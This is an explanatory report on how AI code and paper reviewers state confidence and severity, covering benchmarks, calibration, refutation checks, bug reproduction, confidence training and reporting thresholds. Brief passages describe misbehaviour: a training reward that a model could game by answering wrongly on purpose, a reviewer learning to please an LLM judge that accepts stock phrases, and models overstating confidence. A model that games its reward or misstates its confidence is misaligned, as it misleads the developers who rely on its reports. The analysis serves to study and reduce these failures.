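### Longer lists on PeerReview Bench

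Asking an AI reviewer for more findings doesn't always lower their quality, at least according to an LLM judge. Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench to automatically apply the criteria from their expert study to 78 papers. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's findings that the judge considers correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of human criticisms meeting the same three criteria that the AI reviewer also makes.

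| Reviewer | Findings per paper | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, up to five | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4, up to fifteen | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, up to five | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7, no limit | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |

With the higher limit, GPT-5.4 reported twice as many findings, and recall rose by 16 points without loss of precision. If its first few findings were as good as before, about 97% of the extra ones must have met all three criteria.

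This suggests that low confidence was not the reason GPT-5.4 left findings out. With a limit of five, it listed only 3.6 on average, so most reviews had room for more, yet it added further findings when the limit was raised to fifteen. The limit seems to have acted as a cue for how many findings to give, so the length of GPT-5.4's list is a poor guide to how many flaws it could identify.

The two Claude Opus 4.7 rows show the opposite pattern. OpenAIReview's list was four times as long as the other system's, with precision 14 points lower and recall only two points higher. The two systems use different prompts and procedures, so the model alone doesn't determine how a longer list affects precision and recall.

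The judge is the main weakness of these results. It put GPT-5.2's precision at 88.9%, while the scientists, applying the same criteria to nearly the same set of papers, put it at 60.0%. The figures were 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The judge ranked the three models in the same order as the scientists but greatly exaggerated the differences between them.

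If the judge overrated GPT-5.4's findings as much as GPT-5.2's, the scientists would have accepted about 65% of GPT-5.4's findings instead of 94%. A judge that accepts nearly everything from a model also can't show whether the model's later findings are worse than its earlier ones. The rise in recall is more convincing because it depends on matching criticisms that scientists had already approved. Scientists would need to rate the longer lists to confirm that precision did not fall.

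### Confidence in the whole review

Models do state their confidence in studies of conference reviewing. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Most models' confidence scores averaged 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the human reviewers' confidence scores. For two Qwen models, the gap exceeded one point at one or both of the ICLR meetings in the study.

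Li and colleagues call this a calibration gap, but it measures only how far a model's confidence is from human confidence. A model that copied the average human score would have a gap of zero even if its reviews were full of mistakes. A model's higher confidence could also be justified when the human reviewer knows little about the paper's topic. The study therefore shows that models give higher confidence scores than people, but it doesn't establish that they are overconfident.

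*Pre-review to Peer review* compares each model's confidence with how far its rating was from the human one. When nine models saw only a paper's abstract, their confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. When they saw the full text, nearly all of it was between 0.7 and 1.0, whether the rating was within a point of the human reviewers' or eight to ten points too high. Human ratings are an unreliable standard, but an eight-point error is hard to explain by ordinary disagreement. Reading the full text led the models to report higher confidence, but that confidence was no better at indicating which ratings were wrong.

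SPOT's scores, which cluster near zero, measure how often a model found a known error, while the scores in these two studies are the models' own stated confidence in an overall judgement. The large difference between them therefore doesn't show that models are too confident about papers and too modest about individual errors. A model could give its review a confidence of 0.9 and still have found the paper's fatal error in only one run out of eight.

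## What makes confidence and severity labels more accurate?

Rescaling a reviewer's scores against known outcomes can correct its confidence labels, but it doesn't help the reviewer tell real flaws from false alarms. Telling them apart takes new evidence, and the most convincing kind is a test that reproduces the bug. There are fewer ways to make severity labels more accurate, and hardly anyone has measured whether they work.

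### Rescaling the scores

*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. A team first establishes which of a batch of past findings were real. It then chooses two numbers, $w$ and $\beta$, so that the curve

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ws + \beta)}}$$

fits those outcomes as closely as possible, where $s$ is the raw score. The steepness of the curve depends on $w$, and $\beta$ shifts it sideways.

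In the earlier example of 100 findings, 70% of those labeled 90% were real, as were 30% of those labeled 50%. The curve through both points has $w = 4.24$ and $\beta = -2.97$. It also covers scores the reviewer hasn't used yet:

| Raw confidence | Rescaled |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 78% |

The labels are now calibrated on this batch, but the order of the findings hasn't changed. Whenever $w$ is positive, a higher raw score gives a higher rescaled one, so AUROC stays at 0.69 and a filter that keeps the top 60 findings keeps the same 60. Any rescaling by a single increasing function preserves the order in this way. If the raw scores contain almost no information, $w$ is close to zero and every finding's rescaled score is roughly the overall share of findings that are real.

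### Scoring specific edits

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues tried to improve both the raw score and the curve. They studied code revisions, not review findings. Fourteen open models, all now old, rewrote code to fix a bug, close a security hole or carry out a reviewer's comment, and the researchers used the confidence score to predict whether each rewrite was correct.

A common raw score is the average probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Most tokens in a rewrite are trivial, so a low probability on one of the few that matter barely changes the average. For example, a rewrite with 99 tokens at 99% and one crucial token at 30% averages 98.3%, slightly higher than a rewrite with every token at 98%. Lin and colleagues therefore also tried using the probability of the least likely token as the score, which is 30% for the first rewrite and 98% for the second.

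On bug fixing, this score had a calibration error of 0.04 to 0.08 after Platt scaling, and the rescaled scores covered five to nine of the ten confidence bins. Average probability had a similarly low error for some models, but its scores never covered more than three bins. For some models they all fell into one bin, which is close to giving everything the same confidence.

A single curve did much worse on rewrites that carried out review comments, with errors of up to 0.26 even for the least-likely-token score. Lin and colleagues then grouped cases by their text and raw score and fitted a separate curve to each group. A case unlike any group got the general curve or kept its raw score. Under a generous standard that counts a rewrite as correct if it moved the code any closer to the human's version, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-72B, and nine of the 14 models had an error of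 0.10 or less.

Separate curves can also reorder cases. A raw score of 0.6 might become 80% in one group while 0.7 becomes 40% in another, so grouping could improve ranking as well as calibration. The Brier score improved for 11 of the 14 models on this task, but better calibration alone could explain the improvement.

The results are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the grouping settings by how well they worked on the test cases. But they found that 20% to 40% of the 900 test cases were enough to choose nearly the same settings, so a team would need to label 180 to 360 cases of its own.

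For review findings, the grouping looks more promising than the token score. A review comment often allows several good rewrites, and a model that divides its probability among them gives each a low value without being wrong. On this rewriting task, the probability of the least likely token was worse than the whole-text scores at ranking right rewrites above wrong ones. Findings are written in prose, which allows even more good wordings.

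### Why a calibrator can fail somewhere else

Suppose a team uses the reviewer from the example, with its fitted curve, on a mature code base where only 20% of its findings are real, instead of 54%. The reviewer still gives its higher label to 78% of real findings and 39% of false ones. Because a larger share of the findings are now false, only 33% of those with the higher label are real, compared with the 70% predicted by the curve. Of those with the lower label, only 8% are real, compared with a predicted 30%.

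This failure is easy to repair. The team can keep $w$ and lower $\beta$ by the change in the log odds that a finding is real:

$$\ln\frac{0.54}{0.46} - \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} = 1.55$$

It only needs to estimate one number, the new share of findings that are real, and a modest sample will do.

Calibration is harder to recover when the same score means something different in the new setting. A reviewer that does well on web applications may give equally confident scores on medical device software and be right much less often. Its ranking of issues also gets worse, which a new calibration curve can't fix. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure of their single curve on review comments to a shift of this general kind. The bugs and security holes in their study came from fixed lists of rules, so new cases resembled old ones. But human reviewers can ask for anything, and many of the test cases differed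 from the training cases.

The same problem arises across research fields. A complaint that the authors haven't released their fitted parameters might usually be important in one field but, as the particle physicist in the Nature-family study explained, irrelevant in another. A calibration curve fitted to the first field would overestimate the probability that the complaint is important in the second, even if the reviewer were equally good at noticing what was missing in both fields.

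### Learning from what developers change

A company can avoid paying experts for labels by using its developers' actions instead. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Atlassian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the comments, and GPT-4o-mini judged, yes or no, whether each one fitted the code change. Comments that passed went to the filter described earlier, which Atlassian calls its comment ranker. The ranker predicts from a comment's text whether the developer will change the line.

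In one week of July 2025, 38.7% of the system's comments led to a code change, compared with 44.45% of human reviewers' comments. Atlassian credits the ranker with helping to raise the system's rate while the number of comments stayed about the same, but it hasn't published the rate without the ranker, or the ranker's calibration error or AUROC. The evidence therefore covers only precision, measured by whether a comment led to a changed line.

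A change to the line a review comment points to is weak evidence that the flaw was real or that anyone fixed it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity that isn't positive but accepts −3. A developer reformats the line, and the review comment becomes "outdated" although the function behaves exactly as before. The next revision rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later one fixes the bug, and then a change to another function brings the bug back.

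Alenezi built 441 such histories from small Python programs. When a revision still contained the flaw, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong 72.9% of the time. The histories were artificial and deliberately included such cases, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the rule fails at Atlassian. But Atlassian's label relies on the same "outdated" status.

The label also counts comments as successes when the developer was going to edit those lines anyway, and it can count false comments as successes too. One Atlassian developer's feedback began "Good suggestion. Incorrect.", then said the comment had pointed to something worth explaining in the code. If the developer added that explanation on the same line, the ranker would have trained on a false finding labeled as a success.

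Once the ranker is in use, developers never see the comments it rejects, so nobody learns whether they would have acted on them. If the ranker wrongly learns to reject some type of comment, retraining it on posted comments won't correct the mistake. The company could detect such mistakes by posting a small random sample of rejected comments.

A calibrated probability that a developer will act on a comment would still be worth showing, as long as the tool didn't present it as the probability that the comment is true.

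### Asking a model to refute the finding

A reviewer that has just argued for a finding is a poor judge of it. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports a similar problem in writing code, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of a set of programming problems whether or not it criticised and revised its own answers. The paper attributes this to the model making the same mistakes as a critic that it made as the author. Developers therefore often have a fresh session or a different model judge the finding, and tell it to look for reasons the finding is wrong.

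Having a second model check the findings worked fairly well in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026). DeepSeek models looked for security holes, and a Qwen3 model checked their claims against the code. Precision rose from 52.6% to 62.9%, and false alarms on 130 harmless samples fell from 119 to 78. Those figures imply 132 correct detections both with and without the checker, so it removed false alarms without losing any real holes.

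Everything the checker rejected was false, but only 63% of what it accepted was real. As a confidence label, its verdict has an AUROC of about 0.67, a little better than ByteDance's filter. The researchers credit the use of a different model family, but they compared results with and without a checker, which doesn't show that a second DeepSeek model would have done worse.

Refutation was much less effective on criticisms of papers. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to filter the reviews of 53 papers, removing every criticism it didn't consider correct, significant and well supported. They then compared the results with the scientists' ratings. The average numbers per paper were:

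| Criticisms from | Good: before → after | Not good: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three AI reviewers | 7.5 → 5.9 | 5.2 → 3.5 |
| Three human reviewers | 11.2 → 6.5 | 14.6 → 5.3 |

A criticism counts as good here if the scientists judged that it met all three criteria. The filter removed an average of 3.3 AI criticisms per paper, and about half of those were good. It raised the share of AI criticisms that were good only from 59% to 63%, and it removed a fifth of the good ones. Its verdicts imply an AUROC of roughly 0.56 on AI criticisms and 0.61 on human ones. GPT-5.4 wasn't told to argue against each criticism, and a prompt that told it to might work better.

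It might also fail completely. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to attack the claim, that unanimously agreed OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to malformed ones. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### Running a test

A test gives a checker evidence that the original reviewer didn't have. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) evaluates a system that runs code on a suspicious input and uses the code's behaviour to decide whether it is vulnerable. On inputs with known answers, fixed rules were right 97.5% of the time, and adding a model to judge the unclear cases raised this to 98.7%. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the whole check cost about 9 cents per example, compared with $1.23 when the model judged the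 source code.

Those figures show only that the system can interpret a test, because the researchers supplied the inputs. A reviewer with a doubtful finding has to come up with an input that triggers the bug. It may fail because the bug is imaginary, or because the bug only appears under heavy load or on hardware the reviewer doesn't have.

A successful test is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. Take a finding with a 50% chance of being real, and suppose a reviewer can reproduce 60% of real bugs and mistakenly "reproduces" 2% of false ones. For comparison, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model that checked answers to maths problems, accepting 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejecting 16.2% of the right ones. If a model made mistakes about findings at the same rates, the two checks would change the 50% as follows:

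| Check | If the finding passes | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test that reproduces the bug | 97% | 29% |
| Model that judges the finding | 71% | 20% |

A reviewer that drops every finding it can't reproduce will have excellent precision but lose 40% of the real bugs. It would do better to keep these findings and lower their confidence to 29%. Using tests this way improves ranking, and also improves calibration if the team measures how often its reviewer reproduces real bugs.

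Many flaws in papers have no such test. A reviewer can rerun code or look for a counterexample to a theorem, but cannot rerun a clinical trial. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI agents for research in economic theory, warns that a claim may still be wrong after surviving every attempt so far to refute it. If the model that wrote a proof and the model that checks it both treat the same false lemma as true, the check will miss the error. A simulation run with only one set of random numbers can also confirm a claim by chance.

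### Repeating the review

Agreement between runs is useful only to the extent that real flaws recur more often than false alarms. Suppose a first run produces 50 real findings and 50 false ones, and a second run repeats 30 of the real ones. If it also repeats 10 of the false ones, 75% of the repeated findings are real. But if the false alarms come from a misunderstanding built into the model, the second run may repeat 25 of them, and then only 55% are real. A team that assumed the runs were independent would be far too confident in the repeated findings.

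Runs of the same model do not find issues independently. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measures the overlap between two reviews as the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct ones. The overlap was 52.2% for two fresh sessions of the same model and 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

Two reviews by the model that had written the material, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, together found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 weren't significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The author also found problems with how some of the same-model results had been recorded, and excluded one run.

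Whether models share mistakes matters more for confidence, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would coincide a third of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so agreement between the best reviewers may become weaker evidence as they improve.

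A team can still use agreement between runs if it treats the number of runs that report an issue as a raw score and rescales that score using findings that people have checked. Averaging over runs may improve the ranking of issues, and rescaling corrects for errors that the runs share, at least on code similar to the code that people checked.

### Anchoring severity

Rescaling helps less with severity. In the earlier table of 54 real flaws, the expert rated six of the reviewer's 18 "critical" flaws critical, eight major and four minor. A team could replace each label with the expert's most common rating for it, which would turn every "critical" into "major". The labels would then match the expert's on 31 flaws instead of 29, but no flaw would be labeled critical. The team would do better to keep the label and tell users that a third of the flaws that carry it are critical.

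To make the original labels better, the reviewer needs to know the scale the expert is using. A written definition is the obvious start, and some of the products described earlier let each project supply its own. A little evidence suggests that models use such guidance. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues removed parts of Atlassian's prompt one at a time, they found that the review guidelines made the most difference, adding about five percentage points to a measure of how often comments landed where a human reviewer had commented. That measure doesn't cover how severely the reviewer rates the issues it finds.

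Definitions also don't settle the hardest cases. GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper met a seemingly clear standard for a major flaw, "prevents others from reproducing the result." A worked case from particle physics, with an expert's rating and reasons, would have given the model information that the definition couldn't. Collecting such cases for every field would take a lot of work, and experts would disagree about some of them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of severity labels with and without worked cases, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

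Kim and colleagues tried a different reference point in CMU Paper Reviewer, a free service based on the AI reviewers from their study. If an author opts in, the service compares its criticisms with the limitations already stated in the manuscript and marks any overlap. The author can also dispute a criticism, and the model is supposed to defend it if it is valid and concede if it isn't.

Checking a paper's stated limitations is a reasonable way to spot some unfair criticisms. If a paper says that it studied only mice, a reviewer shouldn't present the lack of human data as a discovery. But admitting a flaw doesn't make it less harmful, and the paper still has a serious flaw if its main conclusion depends on human data. If an admission automatically lowered the severity, authors could protect themselves by listing every weakness they could think of. The check also misses a field's accepted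 norms, because authors don't usually list these as limitations. The CERN paper, for example, had no reason to list its unpublished parameters.

The debate can supply that context, since the author could explain what CERN normally publishes. But the author also wants to win, and a model that gives in too easily would lower the severity of valid criticisms. Kim and colleagues report no separate test of either feature, and their benchmark scores for the service don't measure exaggeration.

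### Rewarding accurate confidence in training

Instead of correcting confidence afterwards, developers can train a model to state it accurately. The best-known method is RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty.

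Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model's expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, and 0.45 if it states 90% or 50%. Whatever the true probability is, stating it gives the highest expected reward. That reward is $p^2$ for an answer with probability $p$ of being right, so the model can also increase it by making its answers more accurate.

A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but because it has no upper limit, the model could learn to give wrong answers on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, honestly reported with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

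RLCR trains models on the answers they give to questions. No published study appears to have used it, or a similar method, to train a reviewer on its individual findings. A reviewer chooses how many findings to make, so applying RLCR directly would reward it for adding doubtful ones. Each finding with an accurately stated confidence of $p$ would add $p^2$ to the expected reward, so a hundred findings with a 10% chance each of being real would add as much as one certain bug. To prevent this, developers would have to subtract a fixed penalty for each finding. With a penalty of 0.25, for example, only findings with more than a 50% chance of being real would increase the expected reward.

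Even for answers, the reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that limited training data and unfamiliar cases can still leave the model miscalibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model learns only from confidence values it produces during training. If it almost always outputs 90% or more, it has little chance to learn that 40% would have earned a better reward.

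Training a reviewer would also require a verdict on every finding, and the source of those verdicts would affect what the reviewer learned. If only planted errors counted as real, it would learn to assign low confidence to real flaws that nobody had planted. If a language model gave the verdicts, the reviewer could learn to write whatever that model accepts. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B, as a judge, accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers 80.6% of the time on average, although OpenAI's o1 did so only 6.0% of the time. Bugs that a test has reproduced would be a safer source of real findings, but training would still need reliable examples of false findings, and a test's failure to reproduce a bug doesn't reliably show that the finding is false.

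## How sure should a reviewer be before it raises a flaw?

How sure a reviewer should be depends on how much harm the flaw would do, so no single confidence threshold suits every flaw. A 5% chance of a bug that would take down a service is worth a few minutes of a developer's time, but a 60% chance of a misleading variable name probably isn't.

### OpenAI's rule

Trębacz and colleagues want OpenAI's code reviewer to report a finding only if the expected benefit of seeing it exceeds the expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the finding is real, $B$ the savings if it is, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the further damage if it is a false alarm, such as a needless change. The developer pays for the check either way, so the expected value of reporting the finding is

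$$pB - V - (1-p)F$$

This is positive when $p(B + F) > V + F$, which gives the threshold

$$p > \frac{V + F}{B + F}$$

OpenAI doesn't publish values for these costs. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10:

| Flaw | Minutes saved if real | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 600 | 15/610 = 2.5% |
| Moderate | 60 | 15/70 = 21% |
| Nit | 10 | 15/20 = 75% |

If checking a flaw takes more time than catching it saves, the threshold is above 100%, and the reviewer should leave the flaw out even when certain it is real. OpenAI's example of a typo in a private research notebook is probably such a case.

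In the rule, $p$ has to be the probability that the flaw is real, regardless of how important the flaw is. A score that mixes the two, like the one in Anthropic's plugin, would count importance twice, once in $p$ and again in $B$.

The time a comment saves also matters when comparing tools. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI review comments on open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 54.8% of Codex's. But only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments were about missing or incorrect functionality, compared with 89% of Codex's. Resolved comments about functionality therefore made up 13% of all Copilot's comments and 49% of all Codex's. If those comments save the most time, Codex's comments saved more time on average despite their lower resolution rate.

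### What a flat cutoff gets wrong

Suppose a team shows only findings with a stated confidence of at least 80%. It will never see a severe flaw at 40%, which has an expected value of

$$0.4 \times 600 - 5 - 0.6 \times 10 = 229 \text{ minutes}$$

Raising a nit that the reviewer labels 80% but that really has a 60% chance of being real loses 3 minutes on average (6 − 5 − 4). It would have gained 1 minute if the chance had really been 80%. Overconfidence changes the decision because the nit is close to its threshold. For the severe flaw, an error of 20 points either way would make no difference, since 20% and 60% are both far above its 2.5% threshold.

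With these costs, 80% is the right threshold only for flaws that save about 9 minutes. Some teams set the bar even higher. Supabase's *Copilot Code Review Instructions* (2026) tell Copilot to comment only when it is more than 85% confident, because the team acts on fewer than 20% of its default suggestions. The frustration is understandable, but for 85% to be the right threshold for a moderate flaw, each false alarm would have to do about five hours of damage. (If Copilot is overconfident, its "85%" may mean something lower, which would make the rule less strict than it looks.)

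A reviewer that exaggerates severity will raise nits it should have filtered out. Raising a nit that has a 30% chance of being real loses the team 9 minutes on average, and the 75% threshold for nits would stop it. If the reviewer calls the nit moderate, the threshold falls to 21% and raising it appears to save 6 minutes. Understating severity can lose much more time. If the reviewer mistakes the severe flaw, which has a 40% chance of being real, for a nit, the filter drops it and the team loses 229 minutes on average, about as much as it would lose by raising 25 of those nits.

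A team that knows how often its severity labels are wrong can adjust its thresholds to account for the errors. In the earlier table of 54 real flaws, the reviewer labeled 18 "minor", but the expert rated one of those critical and three major. If catching a critical, major or minor flaw saves 600, 60 or 10 minutes, catching a flaw labeled "minor" saves 51 minutes on average, and the threshold for that label should be 25%, not 75%. The threshold for a "critical" label should rise from 2.5% to 6%. The less reliable the severity labels are, the closer together the thresholds should be. A team would need many checked findings to estimate these thresholds well, since one critical flaw accounts for about two-thirds of the time saved by catching the 18 flaws labeled "minor".

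### What false alarms do to attention

The rule treats each finding separately. At a threshold of 2.5%, it would allow about 40 false alarms for every severe bug, and a developer who has just dismissed 40 outage warnings may not spend five minutes checking the next one.

There is some evidence that noise has this effect. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft and interviewed 24. Of those asked about problems with AI review, 42% said they ran into nitpicking at least half the time, 39% too many comments, and 35% inaccurate comments. Forty-five percent said that code authors often didn't engage with AI comments at all. One interviewee expected people to ignore the company's review bot because its first versions had been noisy. Cloudflare gives a similar reason for telling its reviewers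 what not to flag, and its system averages only about 1.2 findings per review.

The most common complaint in the Microsoft survey, though, was that AI comments missed important issues (54%). Requiring more confidence for every kind of finding would reduce the noise but make the reviewer miss more of these issues.

People can also stop looking closely for reasons other than false alarms. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate for that code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% less inline feedback, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Because they were reviewing an AI's code rather than its findings, the study supports the general idea of habituation more than the specific claim about false alarms.

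$F$ can include lost attention. Suppose each false alarm makes a developer one percentage point less likely to check each of the next ten severe findings, and each of those is worth 229 minutes. That adds 23 minutes to $F$, for a total of 33 minutes per false alarm. The thresholds rise to 6% for a severe flaw, 41% for a moderate one and 88% for a nit. So even a fairly strong effect on attention doesn't justify an 80% threshold for severe flaws.

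Checking a comment may also take longer than five minutes. In the Microsoft survey, 28% said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. If a check takes 30 minutes, the threshold for a moderate flaw rises from 21% to 57%. Comments can delay a merge as well. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company where developers accepted 73.8% of a bot's comments. The average time to close a pull request there rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though something else may have caused part of that increase.

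The rule can roughly estimate how much time a noisy reviewer wastes. In tests reported in *OpenCodeReview*, one Claude Code setup posted 4,580 comments on 200 pull requests, or about 23 per pull request. At five minutes per comment, checking those 23 would take nearly two hours. Only 7.2% of the comments matched a known issue. If those were the only real findings and all were moderate, each comment would lose about 10 minutes on average. OpenCodeReview's own system posted between 465 and 1,096 comments, and under the same assumptions each would gain 3 to 11 minutes on average. Some of the unmatched comments surely identified real issues, so these estimates are too low for both systems.

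### Limits on nits

Anthropic suggests that teams tell its Code Review service to post at most five nits per review and give the number of any others in the summary. By OpenAI's rule alone, this cap would be a mistake, because twenty nits that are certainly real are worth 100 minutes, and posting only five gives up 75 of those minutes.

The cap makes sense if extra comments make developers more likely to miss important ones. Suppose the same review also flags a severe bug that is certainly real, and noticing it is worth 595 minutes. The 15 extra nits do more harm than good if they reduce the developer's chance of noticing that bug by 13 percentage points, which is plausible in a list of 21 comments. Sorting the list by severity would reduce this problem, and the cap is less useful when a review has no serious findings.

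Anthropic also suggests reporting no new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds over style. This is easier to justify, because the author has to check a late nit and may also have to go through another round of review.

Anthropic's example instruction for a folder of helper scripts is to report a problem only if it is "near-certain and severe". The bar should be higher where bugs do less harm, but this instruction requires both near-certainty and severity, whereas OpenAI's rule allows more doubt when the problem is more severe. If the worst bug in a script would waste an hour, it is worth raising at 21% confidence, which is far below near-certainty.

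A team can also limit the number of comments. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), models score each comment from 1 to 7 on three questions: whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake, and how severe the problem is. The system discards comments that score 4 or below on either of the first two, sorts the rest by severity and keeps the top few. Sorting by severity is a reasonable shortcut, since a severe flaw with a 40% chance of being real is worth more than a moderate flaw that is certain (229 minutes against 55). However, the system discards doubtful findings before it considers their severity, so it can lose the same severe flaws as a flat cutoff.

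### Options for findings below the bar

A finding that isn't worth an ordinary comment may still be worth mentioning in a cheaper way:

| Option | Effect on the costs | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment labeled as tentative | A false alarm does less damage | Moderate flaws just below the bar |
| Question to the author | Checking is quick if the author knows the answer | Doubts about what the code should do |
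| Count in the summary | Reading it takes seconds, but nobody can fix a flaw from a count | Many similar nits |
| Silence | No cost to the reader, but any real flaw is lost | Nits that take longer to check than they save |

Raising a moderate flaw that has a 15% chance of being real loses 4.5 minutes on average if the reviewer writes it as an ordinary comment. If labeling the comment "tentative" cuts the damage of a false alarm from 10 minutes to 3, the comment gains 1.5 minutes on average. Raising the flaw as a question gains 6.3 minutes if the author can answer in one minute and a false alarm does only 2 minutes of damage.

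Many of the comments that developers reject would be better phrased as questions. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that were still marked unresolved. In 112 of them, the developer said the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was wrong or made up. In one case, an agent flagged an alert that took a while to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. The agent was right about what the code did and lacked only the information that the delay was intended.

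A question works less well if the author would have to investigate to answer it, for example to find out whether two processes can interfere with each other. If an AI agent wrote the code, the author may also not know why it was written that way. And many authors won't answer. In the study, only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had any reply. A reviewer shouldn't take no reply as a sign that the code is fine.

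A tentative comment can be misread because people differ substantially in how much uncertainty they infer from the same hedging phrase (*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, 2025). "This might leak memory" could mean a 20% chance to one developer and a 60% chance to another. A stated probability is clearer, provided it is calibrated.

Brevity also helps. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments, so several sentences of caveats could cause a developer to skip a real bug. The best predictor of whether a comment was resolved was a suggested fix that the developer could apply directly. This may be partly because fixes are easier to write for simple problems. When a finding is doubtful, a ready-made fix could be harmful, because it makes accepting the comment quicker than checking it. One developer interviewed by Newman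 and colleagues described AI comments that made no sense but seemed plausible enough for people to change the code and introduce problems.

Grouping repeated nits is better than giving a bare count. GitHub (2026) says Copilot now combines similar comments, so it suggests a better variable name once instead of everywhere the variable appears.

### Report everything, then filter

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* recommends asking the model to report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, with a confidence level and estimated severity for each, and leaving the filtering to a later step. Anthropic says the model follows instructions such as "be conservative" more literally than earlier models did, so it may investigate just as thoroughly and find the same bugs but leave out those it considers below the threshold for reporting. This typically raises precision but can lower recall.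 *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives the same advice for a newer model, and neither guide includes figures.

The advice fits OpenAI's rule well. The right thresholds depend on how much misses and false alarms harm a particular team, information the model usually lacks. If the team keeps the full list, it can change the thresholds without running another review and ask experts to check some of the hidden findings. If a single step has to do both jobs, Anthropic recommends a concrete bar, such as reporting any bug that could cause a test failure, instead of a word like "important".

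Filtering findings by confidence only works if their scores differ enough. When Lin and colleagues simulated withholding low-confidence code revisions, some models' scores covered such a narrow range that the result was about the same as showing everything.

### Do people use the labels well?

There is little direct evidence on how sure a reviewer should be before it raises a flaw. Copilot labels each comment High, Medium or Low. GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* says the labels are meant to help people prioritise, but GitHub hasn't published data on whether they do. The labels cover only severity, so a comment with a 5% chance of describing a severe bug could look the same as one with a 95% chance.

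In the Microsoft survey, 89% of respondents said they had checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignored the comments. This suggests few people accept the comments blindly, although people may overstate how careful they are. Only 15% had used AI to prioritise the comments it generated.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), a study outside code review, finds that people trust overconfident models too much. A false finding labeled 95% confident could therefore do more damage than one with no label, because a developer may not check it.

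It's still only an assumption that a "tentative" label makes a false alarm less harmful. Researchers could test it by giving developers the same findings with accurate labels, inflated labels or no labels, then comparing how many real bugs they fix, how many false alarms they act on and how long they take. No study of this kind seems to exist for review findings.

### When a finding can block a merge or sink a paper

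A false alarm does more harm if it blocks a merge. Suppose it wastes two hours when it does, instead of the 10 minutes it wastes when it is only reported. The threshold then rises from 2.5% to 17% for a severe flaw, from 21% to 69% for a moderate one, and from 75% to 96% for a nit. A reviewer that can both report flaws and block merges therefore needs a separate threshold for each action, because a severe flaw with a 10% chance of being real is worth reporting but not worth blocking a merge over.

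By default, Anthropic's Code Review doesn't block merges. A team can write a rule that blocks them based on the number of findings at each severity level. Those counts don't include confidence, so a rule that blocks on any "Important" finding applies equally to doubtful and certain findings. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number of approvals a change needs, and advises teams to require approval from a person responsible for that code.

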